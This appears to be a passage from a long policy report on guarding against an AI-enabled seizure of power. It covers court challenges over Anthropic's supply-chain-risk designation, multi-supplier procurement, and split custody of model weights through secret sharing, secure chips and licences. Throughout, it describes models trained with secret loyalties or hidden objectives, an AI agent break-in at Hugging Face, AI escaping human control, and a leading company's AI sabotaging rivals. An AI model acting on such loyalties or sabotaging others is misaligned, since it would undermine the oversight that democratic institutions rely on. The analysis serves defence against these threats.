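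Her warning matters for one of the main technical safeguards against a coup, training AI to refuse unlawful orders. On the majority's reading, a company that trains refusals into a model could be a supply-chain risk even if it does so openly and for good reasons. The department asked only for lawful uses, so a model that refused only unlawful orders might be acceptable. But the executive's lawyers decide first what is lawful, and a model that disagreed with them would look like the unreliable product Katsas described.

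The same reading would help against a company that tried to seize power, because an official who suspected a secret loyalty in a model could exclude the model without first proving that anyone at the company meant harm. A narrower law could keep that authority without letting officials use it to punish open disagreement, for instance by exempting restrictions that a supplier has disclosed in its contract.

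On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, supports the request with records of what Congress meant the law to do. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in mid-November. In October, the government's appeal against Lin's March injunction was also pending before the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states.

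### How fast the courts worked, and how the executive responded

Lin ruled 27 days after the announcements, and her order took effect a week later. She issued her final judgment exactly six months after the announcements. The D.C. Circuit took 30 days to refuse interim relief and 200 days to decide the case. In early March the department had ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, so that deadline passed about three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled. If Anthropic had won there, it would have been asking to return to systems from which its products were supposed to have been removed already.

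Thirty-four days is quick for American litigation, but this case involved one company, public evidence and excellent lawyers. A president who was replacing officials with AI could do a great deal in that time.

The executive largely obeyed Lin's first order. Wiley reports that on 3 April, the day after the order took effect, the agency that buys technology for the civilian government restored Anthropic's products. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* describes reports that employees and contractors could continue using Claude.

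The government also appealed, then persuaded the Ninth Circuit to wait until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. After one of the government's defeats in San Francisco, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* reports. He was right, because Lin had no power over the designation under the 2018 law. Neither judgment shows that the June order barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's best models was a reprisal. But an executive branch that wants to pressure an AI company has many legal powers to choose from, and the company has to challenge each one separately.

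The courts were asked whether the government could punish a supplier for refusing its demands, not whether it could use AI for mass surveillance. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not have stopped the department from buying unrestricted AI. OpenAI had announced a deal with it within hours of the department's break with Anthropic.

### Do officials obey court orders?

The Anthropic case is one of hundreds in which judges have ruled on the second Trump administration's actions. The Washington Post counted 165 lawsuits in which courts had ruled against the administration by mid-July 2025 (*Trump officials accused of defying 1 in 3 judges who ruled against him*, 2025). In 57 of them, about 35%, judges or plaintiffs accused officials of defying or frustrating the court. These were accusations, some of which officials disputed, so the figure does not measure how often officials disobeyed.

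Judges have made narrower counts in immigration cases. In January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, listed 96 orders that the immigration enforcement agency had violated in 74 cases since the start of the month. In New Jersey the Justice Department reviewed about 550 detention cases and admitted to violating a little over 50 orders. Many of these violations were missed deadlines or transfers that a judge had forbidden. An overwhelmed office can commit such violations without intending to defy the courts, but a transferred detainee may already be in another state by the time a judge finds out.

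Officials have more often obeyed court orders late or in part than openly refused them. In April 2025 the Supreme Court told the administration to facilitate the return of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom officials had wrongly deported to a prison in El Salvador. He came back eight weeks later, to face criminal charges. The executive had put him where no American judge could reach him, and a president could put model weights out of judges' reach by moving them to a secret military site.

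In October 2025 Trump ordered National Guard troops to the Chicago area against the wishes of the governor of Illinois. A federal judge blocked the deployment within a week. In December the Supreme Court declined to lift her order, and days later Trump announced that he would withdraw troops from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland. Judges can therefore stop a president from using the military at home, at least when the deployment is public, a state objects and the president has not invoked the Insurrection Act. The troops also had commanders who would follow a court order. If AI controlled the force, a judge would need to reach someone able and willing to change the AI's instructions.

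Judges have few ways to force an unwilling president to comply. They can fine officials or jail them for contempt, but the US marshals who would make the arrests work for the Justice Department. Contempt proceedings are also slow. A judge in Washington began a contempt inquiry over deportation flights that left in March 2025, and appeals were still holding it up nine months later.

### Cases that judges may never hear

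Anthropic could sue because Trump and Hegseth had attacked it by name. A citizen who suspected the government of using AI to watch political opponents would find it much harder to sue. Federal courts hear cases only from people with standing, which means a real or imminent injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court turned away lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who feared that the government was intercepting their calls abroad but could not prove it, because the programme was secret.

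Even a person with standing may be denied the evidence they need. Under the state secrets privilege, the government can withhold information whose disclosure would endanger national security, and judges sometimes have to dismiss a case that cannot proceed without it. The Supreme Court established the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), when it let the Air Force withhold a report on a fatal plane crash from the victims' widows, even though no judge had read it. The report, made public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment on board. In San Francisco, Lin could reject Michael's memorandum because she was able to read it and compare it with the facts. A president using AI inside a waived military programme would have good grounds to keep such a document from a judge.

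A court's order can also protect fewer people than before. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to block a policy for the whole country when protecting the people who sued would be enough. This made no difference to Anthropic, since the measures were aimed at one company. But if a president introduced an AI system that unlawfully stopped benefits or denied people the vote, a judge might protect only the plaintiffs. Lawyers could still bring a class action for everyone affected, or ask the court to set aside the agency's decision, as Judge Lin set aside the designation. Both routes take time, and the government can ask the Supreme Court to suspend an order while the case continues. The Court granted most of the administration's requests of this kind in 2025.

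### When the defendant is a company

Courts are in a stronger position when they rule against a company. A company has no army and cannot claim deference on military matters, and if it ignores a judgment, officials can seize its money and property. In most cases the executive has good reason to help enforce the judgment.

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a July cybersecurity test in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Such a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records and let lawyers question its staff under oath. That could expose a secret loyalty that outside testers had missed, if someone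 suspected enough to ask the right questions.

The suit also shows why courts are a poor first line of defence against a company. California filed it four months after the break-in, and the case may last for years. The break-in left a victim who could report it, but a chief executive who secretly trained models to obey him might give nobody a reason to sue until he used them.

Unlike Congress and the federal courts, a state can enforce its own courts' judgments with its own officers, so it could act against a company that the president was protecting. But federal law overrides state law where they conflict, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. If a company were helping a president take power, the department could side with it in court and argue that national security required the case to stop.

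### Verdict

Courts can protect people and companies that the president attacks openly. In Anthropic's case, they narrowed a ban across the whole government and the defence industry to exclusion from one department's supply chain. Courts are much weaker when the president acts in secret, during a war, or with a supplier that does not object, and they depend on officials to carry out their orders.

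If a company tries to seize power alone, courts are a strong safeguard once someone has discovered the plot, because the executive or a state can enforce the judgment. Courts are unlikely to discover it themselves. If the president and the company work together, the company will not sue and the executive can withhold the evidence, so a case would probably have to begin with a state government or an employee willing to talk.

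## Requiring several AI companies instead of one

Anthropic could sue the Department of War because it was a separate company with other customers. If the government had already merged American AI development into one project, a manager might have settled the same disagreement by overruling some engineers. Some writers therefore want to keep several developers in business and make the government buy from more than one, so that nobody controls all of the country's most capable AI.

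### How the rule would work

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent developers. Each would train its own models, so a secret loyalty in one company's models would not reach the others. Once deployed, the companies' systems would also monitor each other. If one company's drones began moving towards the Capitol without orders, another company's software could raise the alarm.

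Rival companies could audit a model for secret loyalties before the government deployed it. They have the expertise, and they would win customers by exposing a competitor. That could also tempt them to make false accusations, so a neutral body would have to judge their findings.

Auditors also need access. Forethought cites an experiment in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. The teams that could study the training data found the objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. Few companies would show a competitor their training data, though auditors might be able to question an AI system that has read the data but cannot reveal trade secrets.

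The rule would also have to stop one developer from pulling far ahead. Competition helps, because a company that keeps its best model to itself loses sales to one that doesn't. If that isn't enough, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar suggest in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that a government could make the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The government could also require it to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best.

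Buying from several suppliers makes it less likely that all of a government's AI is corrupt, but more likely that some of it is. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of supplying models with a secret loyalty that nobody catches. With one supplier, a government faces a 5% chance that all its AI is corrupt. With three independent suppliers, the chance that all three are corrupt falls to one in 8,000, but the chance that at least one is corrupt rises to 14%.

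One corrupt supplier might be enough for a plot to succeed. A company that supplied a third of the military's machines would have far more than the 10% that Davidson thinks a plotter needs. To prevent this, the other suppliers' machines would have to be ready to resist, or the department would have to limit how many weapons depended on any one company.

### Is one project more dangerous than several?

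Davidson and Hadshar consider what would happen if the US government merged all Western AGI projects, or shut down all but the leading one. Their best guess is that this would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though they stress they are very uncertain.

A single project would have no competitors with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct, and less reason to sell its best AI to everyone else. The president has limited time, so he could also involve himself much more deeply in one project than in five. Congress could require a single project to share its models and stay out of politics, but the project's leaders might drop these policies once they were powerful enough, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive.

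Supporters of a single project worry that companies afraid of being overtaken may neglect safety and refuse to slow down as AI approaches superintelligence. Merging the American companies would end the race between them, and pooling their chips might give the United States a big enough lead over China to pause at a dangerous moment. Davidson and Hadshar reply that regulation could restrain racing at home, and that China might respond to an American merger by speeding up. But they accept that racing could also help a usurper, because a chief executive in a close race has a better excuse for skipping the checks that would reveal a secret loyalty.

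A single project would have fewer systems to defend and the government's best security, but it would also be a more tempting target. When Davidson and Hadshar posted their argument on LessWrong, one commenter objected that several projects are only as secure as the weakest. Another gave the example of a thief with a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single project. With three projects, the thief might have only a 33% chance against each, but a 70% chance of stealing from at least one. One author replied that each project only has to be secure enough, and that the government could probably protect two to five projects to a very high standard.

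The longest exchange was about AI that escapes human control. A commenter compared building AGI to drawing balls from an urn, where some balls are AIs that would turn on people. One bad ball could be catastrophic, so the commenter wanted as few projects drawing as possible. A co-author answered that a single responsible company might find a way to make AI safe and show the others that it worked. The co-author later became more worried about racing, and wrote that two projects were probably better than one but also better than six.

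Another commenter pointed out that a single project is easier to stop because fewer people have to agree. That helps if the AI is dangerous, but it would also make the project easier for a president to take over. Whether to prefer a single project therefore depends largely on which danger seems greater. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%. Someone who thought it was 50% might reasonably accept more concentration of power to reduce it.

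One compromise would have a single project train the basic models and more than five companies adapt and sell them. That would stop the project from charging monopoly prices or spending its profits on lobbying. It would protect much less against secret loyalties, because every company's product would be built on the same model, and Forethought warns that a plotter could design a loyalty to survive later training.

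### What the other companies did in February 2026

When the Department of War threatened Anthropic in February 2026, Claude was the only AI model on its classified networks. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were available on unclassified systems, without their usual safeguards. The department was negotiating with all three companies about classified work, and a source told Axios that the dispute with Anthropic helped show them what the department would expect.

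Elon Musk's xAI agreed first. By 23 February it had accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic was resisting, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Officials admitted that replacing Claude would still be very difficult, so the deal did not solve the department's problem.

For about a day, the other companies seemed ready to resist. On 26 February OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff in a memo that OpenAI also opposed using AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and that this was now "an issue for the whole industry". Employees of OpenAI and Google signed a letter urging their executives to stand firm. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) noted that a common position could make Claude much harder to replace. But Altman also wrote in the memo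 that he wanted a deal with the department, and he announced one the next day.

Google followed in late April, a day after about 600 of its employees asked its chief executive to refuse. On 1 May, in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the War Department announced agreements with eight companies.

| Company | Agreement reached | Permitted use | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | By 23 February | "All lawful use" | None reported |
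| OpenAI | 27 February, amended by 2 March | "All lawful purposes" | No intentional domestic surveillance; models run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's safety software |
| Google | Late April | "Any lawful government purpose" | Advisory limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons |
| NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | By 1 May | "Lawful operational use" | Not public |

The department had less choice than the list suggests. NVIDIA mainly sells chips, while Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are major cloud suppliers. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that Reflection had not yet released a model to the public. She also complained that the department had refused to show Congress the contracts and asked whether it had offered other companies terms it denied to Anthropic.

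OpenAI did win some real protections. Altman soon admitted that the company had rushed its deal, which "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Fortune, 2026). The amended contract forbids deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially, and the department's intelligence agencies cannot use OpenAI's models without a new agreement. OpenAI also runs the models itself and has security-cleared staff working with the department, which should help it notice and block misuse. Anthropic could not do this.

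The limits on weapons are weaker because they require human control only where law or department policy already does. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) argues that later changes to those rules would not loosen the contract, because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. But the published text mostly refers to "applicable law" without giving a date, so the executive's lawyers could argue that new rules apply.

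Google got less in its Pentagon deal. The Next Web reports that the government can ask the company to adjust its safety settings, and the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* quotes a term denying Google any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Google has been more cautious about building weapons directly, and in February it left a $100 million drone-swarm contest after an internal ethics review.

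### A substitute for the government and some help for Anthropic

Having several AI companies gave the department a substitute for Claude, though not immediately. It also gave Anthropic allies in the industry. OpenAI said publicly that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk, and asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms as OpenAI's.

According to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*, 37 employees of Anthropic's rivals Google and OpenAI supported it in court, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, reports that nearly 900 employees of the two companies signed an open letter against the uses Anthropic had refused to allow, and that OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned.

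Microsoft also backed Anthropic in court. It sold the department products that used Claude, and MLex's *Microsoft backs Anthropic bid for restraining order against supply chain risk designation* (2026) quotes Microsoft's warning that it would have to change its products and contracts immediately. Anthropic's business ties gave a much larger company a reason to defend it.

But no major rival withheld its AI from the department to pressure it to leave Anthropic alone. According to The Decoder, Amodei told his staff that Altman was undercutting public support for Anthropic to help the administration punish the company. Altman said he had been trying to calm the dispute. Whatever he intended, his deal made it easier for the department to do without Anthropic.

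Similarly, in 2018 Google stopped analysing drone footage for the Pentagon's Project Maven after staff protests, and Amazon and Microsoft took over the work. The protesters had changed Google's decision, but the Pentagon could still buy the same service elsewhere. Fortune (2026) compares that episode with the 2026 protest, which Google's leaders overruled.

The department says it wants several suppliers to avoid depending on one. An army should not have to rely on a single company, especially one whose chief executive might be plotting a coup. But a president who can easily change suppliers can also drop any that refuse him. Warren cites reports that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to give up its limits.

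The companies might have done better if they had refused together. That is hard to arrange because each can win business by signing while the others hold out, and antitrust law makes competitors wary of agreeing not to sell something. Defence officials also objected to private companies deciding how the government may use AI, and many voters would agree. Congress could avoid both problems by setting minimum limits on that use that apply whichever company supplies the AI. Without them, a president can turn to whichever capable company asks for the fewest limits.

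Competition may help more by spreading access to AI. Anthropic could keep selling Claude to other customers after the department excluded it. As long as several companies sell capable models, members of Congress, state governments and journalists can use AI nearly as good as the executive's to examine what a president is doing. A single project working closely with the president could deny them that access.

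### Could a rival catch a corrupt company?

Rivals can audit a company's models only while their own AI is nearly as good, and in late 2026 the leaders were close. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, five points above the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September, Epoch had found that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so that lead represented about four months of progress. On 17 November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on the index.

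The same study found a wider gap on tasks drawn from Epoch's own work. Measured against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Searching a rival's training records for a hidden loyalty is probably more like those tasks than like a benchmark, so similar benchmark scores may overstate how well one company could audit another.

Outsiders can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can easily take back. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to estimate that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trails the best public closed models by about three months, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, by about six. The US government would be unlikely to trust a Chinese model to check its weapons, so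 it might have to choose between auditing with a weaker model and relying on a rival company.

These figures compare publicly available models. A plotter would have the company's newest internal model, and his lead could grow quickly. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI completely takes over AI research. A rival four months behind might then be as poorly equipped to inspect the plotter's model as someone using GPT-2 to inspect ChatGPT.

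A company with that much of a lead might attack its competitors before anyone inspects it. Forethought warns that it could hack them, sabotage their training and perhaps make their models secretly loyal too. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that one AI company's systems can already attack another company.

### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

A company's board might be able to stop a chief executive before any rival noticed a problem. OpenAI had an unusually independent board in 2023. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors had a duty to ensure that AGI benefited humanity, even if investors lost money. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but they gave few details.

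By Monday, Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, was offering jobs to Altman and his colleagues. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Those employees included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. OpenAI announced Altman's return late on 21 November, less than five days after his dismissal. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

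Nothing suggests that Altman was trying to seize power, and his staff may have been right to want him back. A law firm that later reviewed the affair for OpenAI found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Still, the board had clear legal power to dismiss its chief executive and could not make the decision last, because it had lost the support of the employees and of Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's money and computers. Competition for talent weakened the board further, because Microsoft had offered to hire the staff.

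If AI did most of a company's research, employees' threats to resign would matter much less. The board could dismiss a chief executive without losing its workforce if the AI systems and the people who controlled access to them followed the board's instructions. If they followed the chief executive's instead, he could ignore both the board and the staff. The board would need to settle whose instructions they would follow before it had a reason to dismiss anyone.

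### What the companies have in common

Requiring several companies offers less protection if they all depend on the same suppliers. Most leading developers use NVIDIA's chips, and TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including those Google designs for itself. A hidden flaw in widely used chips could expose several companies at once.

Some developers also rent computers from their competitors. Anthropic uses Google's cloud, and Fortune reported in May 2026 that Anthropic was renting a data centre from Musk, whose AI company had been the first to accept the department's terms. A competitor who wanted to help a president could cut off a developer that refused to help.

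The leading American developers also answer to the same president. His administration used legal powers against Anthropic that he could use against any of the others. Adding more American companies would not change this. Developers in allied countries might, but Davidson and Hadshar assumed in 2024 that no country except the United States and China would have a plausible AGI project in time.

The easiest shared weakness to miss is an AI model that helps build other systems. Forethought points out that separate military contractors could all use one company's AI to design their products, and a secret loyalty in that AI could then spread to all of those products. In a simpler case, Reuters' *Microsoft backs Anthropic in amicus brief to halt US DOD's 'supply-chain risk'* (2026) notes that Microsoft builds Anthropic's technology into products it sells to the military. A department that bought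 from both Microsoft and Anthropic might think it had two independent systems when both relied on Claude.

A rule requiring several suppliers should therefore count independent models instead of contracts. Each supplier would have to disclose which AI systems wrote its code and produced its training data, and whose chips and data centres it used. The department could then check that a single corrupted model or hostile chip or data-centre provider would not disable every supplier's systems.

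### Verdict

Requiring several AI companies would do little to stop a president from getting the AI he needs to seize power, because he needs only one capable supplier willing to accept his terms. The rule would still help by leaving good AI in the hands of people he does not control and by keeping companies independent enough to sue him or warn the public. Legal limits binding every supplier would make the rule much stronger.

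The rule works better against a company acting alone than against one working with the president. Rivals have the skill and motive to expose a secret loyalty in the company's models, as long as they can see the training data and their own models are nearly as capable. They might lose that ability within months if one company automated AI research first. A president working with a company could exclude its rivals from government systems and shield it from their audits.

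## Splitting custody of the model weights

Even a president with a willing supplier needs a copy of the model. William MacAskill's plan for an international AGI project, published on Forethought's website, would encrypt the model's weights and give each of the nine founding countries a part. Nobody could decrypt the weights unless two thirds of the founding countries agreed. The plan calls for this only "if technically feasible". Cryptographers have known since the 1970s how to share control of a stored secret, but it is much harder to let people use a model without letting them copy it.

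### How to share a secret

The method is called threshold secret sharing, and the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known version in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The person setting up the scheme, called the dealer, picks another number at random, say 5, and uses the line 7 + 5x. The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means dividing by 17 and keeping only the remainder. Each person receives the height of the line at one point:

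- at x = 1, 7 + 5 = 12
- at x = 2, 7 + 10 = 17, which leaves 0
- at x = 3, 7 + 15 = 22, which leaves 5

If the people with shares 12 and 0 meet, they can see that the line changes by −12 in one step, which equals +5 modulo 17. They subtract 5 from 12 to step back from x = 1 to x = 0, and get 7. The people with 0 and 5 also find a slope of 5. They step back twice from 0 and reach −10, which is 7 modulo 17. The people with 12 and 5 see a change of −7, or 10 modulo 17, over two steps. That is also 5 per step, so they get 12 − 5 = 7.

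A person with only one share learns nothing about the secret. Someone with the share 12 knows only that the line passes through 12 at x = 1. If the secret were 3, a slope of 9 would produce that share. If the secret were 15, a slope of 14 would produce it, because 15 + 14 = 29, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 17 are still equally likely and even a superintelligence with one share could only guess. A real scheme works the same way, with a far larger prime number in place of 17.

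### Six shares out of nine

For MacAskill's rule, the dealer would replace the line with a curve whose formula includes powers of x up to the fifth. It takes six points to determine such a curve, and each founder would get one. Six governments could unlock the weights by pooling their shares, but five would know no more than an outsider. Any four could block the others by withholding their shares.

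The weights might fill terabytes, so in practice the project would encrypt them with a short key and split the key instead of the weights. Copies of the encrypted file could then be stored anywhere.

American officials would probably object that six allies could unlock the weights without the United States under this rule, since 28 of the 84 possible groups of six founders leave it out. A two-part lock would solve this. The dealer would make two pieces that are useless apart, give one to the United States, and share the other among the eight allies so that any five could recover it. A president would still need five allies, and the allies could no longer unlock the weights without the president.

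Somebody also has to create the key. If the contractor did this on its own computer, it could keep a copy. If six governments typed their shares into one machine, whoever controlled that machine would have the key from then on. Cryptographic methods can avoid both problems by letting the holders create a key jointly, so that it never exists in one place, and letting each do its part of the decryption without revealing its share. But these methods protect only the key, and the decryption still produces a readable copy of the weights.

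### A running model has to be unlocked

A chip runs a model by multiplying numbers by the weights, so it normally needs the weights in readable form. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI against the most capable states, warns that sensitive data "must exist unencrypted during computation". Whoever controls the building, the chips and the software may therefore be able to copy the weights, and would then need only enough chips to run the model.

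The founders would have to unlock the weights in the United States to use the American half of the project's computers. If a president later occupied those sites, the model would already be running there, and his engineers could try to copy it before anyone cut the power.

A president carrying out a gradual self-coup might not need a copy of the weights, because the government's ordinary access to the model could be enough. The foreign holders would have agreed to unlock the model, but they would not see what officials asked it to do.

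Good security makes the weights harder to copy. Thiergart and colleagues propose "weight enclaves", isolated systems that run only approved software and have a physical limit on how fast data can leave. At one megabit per second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about three months. Their standard also requires two authorised people to approve important operations on the weights, and split keys are one way to enforce this. These measures would work well against a thief on the staff or a foreign spy, but less well against a government that controlled the site, because its technicians could remove the physical limit.

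### Sealing the chip

Confidential computing is designed to protect the weights even from the owner of the machine. A processor decrypts data only inside a sealed area that the rest of the computer cannot read. It can also send a signed statement identifying itself and the software it is running. The founders could require this statement before releasing the key, and approve only software that blocks export of the weights.

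NVIDIA already sells chips with this feature. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that using it slows a model with 8 billion parameters by under 7% and one with 70 billion hardly at all.

The current products suit a customer who distrusts a cloud company's staff, but they are poor protection against a president whose soldiers hold the building, because chipmakers don't promise to resist physical attacks, according to Thiergart and colleagues. An attacker might also extract the weights by combining several operations that are each permitted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that the makers of most advanced chips appear to neglect important precautions, such as having leading outside experts try to break the chips' security.

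Better chips will take years to develop. The task force behind the draft standard wants AI companies to be able to resist the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked experts to rank the field's priorities, and they placed confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth.

The founders would also have to trust the companies, many of them American, that design the chips and sign their software. A president who could force one of them to sign a false update might be able to open every sealed chip it had made.

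### Splitting the computation

Another approach is to compute directly on the shares, so that the weights are never assembled. In the earlier example, the secret 7 was split into the shares 12, 0 and 5. A second secret, 4, can be split using the line 4 + 2x, which gives the shares 6, 8 and 10. If each person adds their two shares, the results are 1, 8 and 15 modulo 17. These are shares of 11, the sum of the secrets, and nobody has learned the 7 or the 4.

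Each holder can do addition alone, but to multiply two secrets, the holders have to exchange messages. A large model may need a hundred billion multiplications for every word it produces, which makes the method far too slow for running the leading models.

A cheaper method is to give each holder a different section of the model. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested how much training someone would need to rebuild a missing section of a model that recognised images or played games. The difficulty depended more on the type and location of the missing section than on its size. The paper concluded that splitting might work where training is very expensive, as it would be for AGI.

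A thief might also collect the sections one at a time. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a defense that continually changes the sections. Roughly, one holder scrambles its results and the next adjusts its weights to undo the scrambling. The whole model behaves as before, but sections stolen at different times do not fit together. The design assumes that most participants are honest. In MacAskill's project, a president could control half the machines, so that assumption might not hold.

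Distance would slow such a model. A signal takes about 70 milliseconds to cross the Atlantic and return, so a model split between Virginia and Britain could generate only about a dozen words a second for each user, though it could serve many users at once. But Britain could stop the model by disconnecting its machines, even if American troops held every site in the United States. The president would then have to rebuild the missing section, and nobody has measured how long that would take with a model of this size.

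### Chips that need repeated approval

Once the founders have unlocked a model, they cannot easily lock it again. Special hardware could make their approval temporary. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that enforces rules. For example, the second processor could block certain work unless the chip has an unexpired licence, similar to the renewable certificates that Belfield describes.

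*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how such a licence could work. The issuer signs a licence stating how much computing the chip may do. The chip checks the signature against a key stored in unalterable memory, and a meter counts the energy or processor cycles the chip uses. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops. If six of the nine founders had to sign every licence, a president who seized the machines could use them only until the current licences ran out.

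Chips could also encrypt the weights during training, so that even the developer would never have a readable copy outside approved machines. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this "model locking" and suggests that several parties could jointly control decryption.

Research on chip licences is at an early stage, and engineers still need to learn how attackers might get round the limits. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the tamper-proof hardware could need several more years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that protecting weights against the strongest states could take many years. A licence restricts only the chips that check for one, so if the weights leaked in readable form, they would run on the ordinary chips that American companies already own.

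### Keeping the machines abroad

The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. Patell and Guest suggest this as a kind of escrow, in which the host could seize or destroy the chips if Washington broke a promise. They proposed it to reassure rivals, but it could also strengthen split custody. If every readable copy of the weights were abroad, a president could not get one by occupying buildings in the United States.

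An America with powerful AI might take the chips back by force. The host country could try to destroy them as soon as it saw trouble, so a president would have to raid a foreign country just as he moved against opponents at home. That would be hard to prepare in secret and would make his intentions obvious.

However, the host could copy the weights, just as an American president could. Spreading sections of the model across several countries would reduce this danger. The bigger difficulty is getting the United States to agree. Patell and Guest think the country is very unlikely today to give up so much of its sovereignty, and MacAskill puts half of the machines in the United States partly to make his plan acceptable there.

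### Old copies and new models

Split custody protects only the copies it covers. If the project adopted the scheme after training a model, the contractor's engineers might already have backups and earlier versions. They could delete these in front of inspectors, but could not prove that no other copy existed. So the scheme has to be in place before training begins.

A president could also train a replacement model. He would have the American half of the computers, and he might have the training software and many of the people who wrote it. If the original training took three months on all the project's machines, repeating it on half of them would take about six. Thiergart and colleagues reserve the strictest controls for the weights, but they also want companies to protect their research software and their models' outputs, because a rival could use either to build a similar model. The founders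 could encrypt the software too, but the engineers would keep what they had learned.

A six-month delay, like a shutdown of the data centres, would keep him dependent on people who could refuse to help. The delay would be shorter if he could use an older model to speed up the research, or if an older model was already good enough for his purposes.

### The keys to the internet's address book

People from several countries already share control of an important secret, the root key of the domain name system. This system matches web addresses to the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures let computers check that the system's answers are genuine, and those signatures ultimately depend on the root key. IANA, which manages the key for the nonprofit ICANN, keeps it in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in Virginia and California.

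About four times a year, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, people meet at one of these sites and use the root key to approve the working keys for three months. Under IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, each ceremony requires about a dozen people, including staff, an outside auditor and three of the site's seven "cryptographic officers". IANA tries to bring at least four officers in case one cannot finish. Members of the public can watch.

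IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) divides control as follows:

| Who | What they keep | How many must take part |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic officers, seven per site | The metal key to a safe deposit box inside the site, which contains cards that activate the device | Three of seven |
| Recovery key share holders | A smart card with a share of the key that unlocks the backups | Five of seven |
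| IANA's staff | The buildings, the devices, the encrypted backups and the deposit boxes | Several, in separate roles |

The officers and recovery holders cannot work for ICANN or for Verisign, the American company that maintains the root of the address system. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* shows that the 21 current holders come from 17 countries, including Brazil, China and Zimbabwe, and that only three are American.

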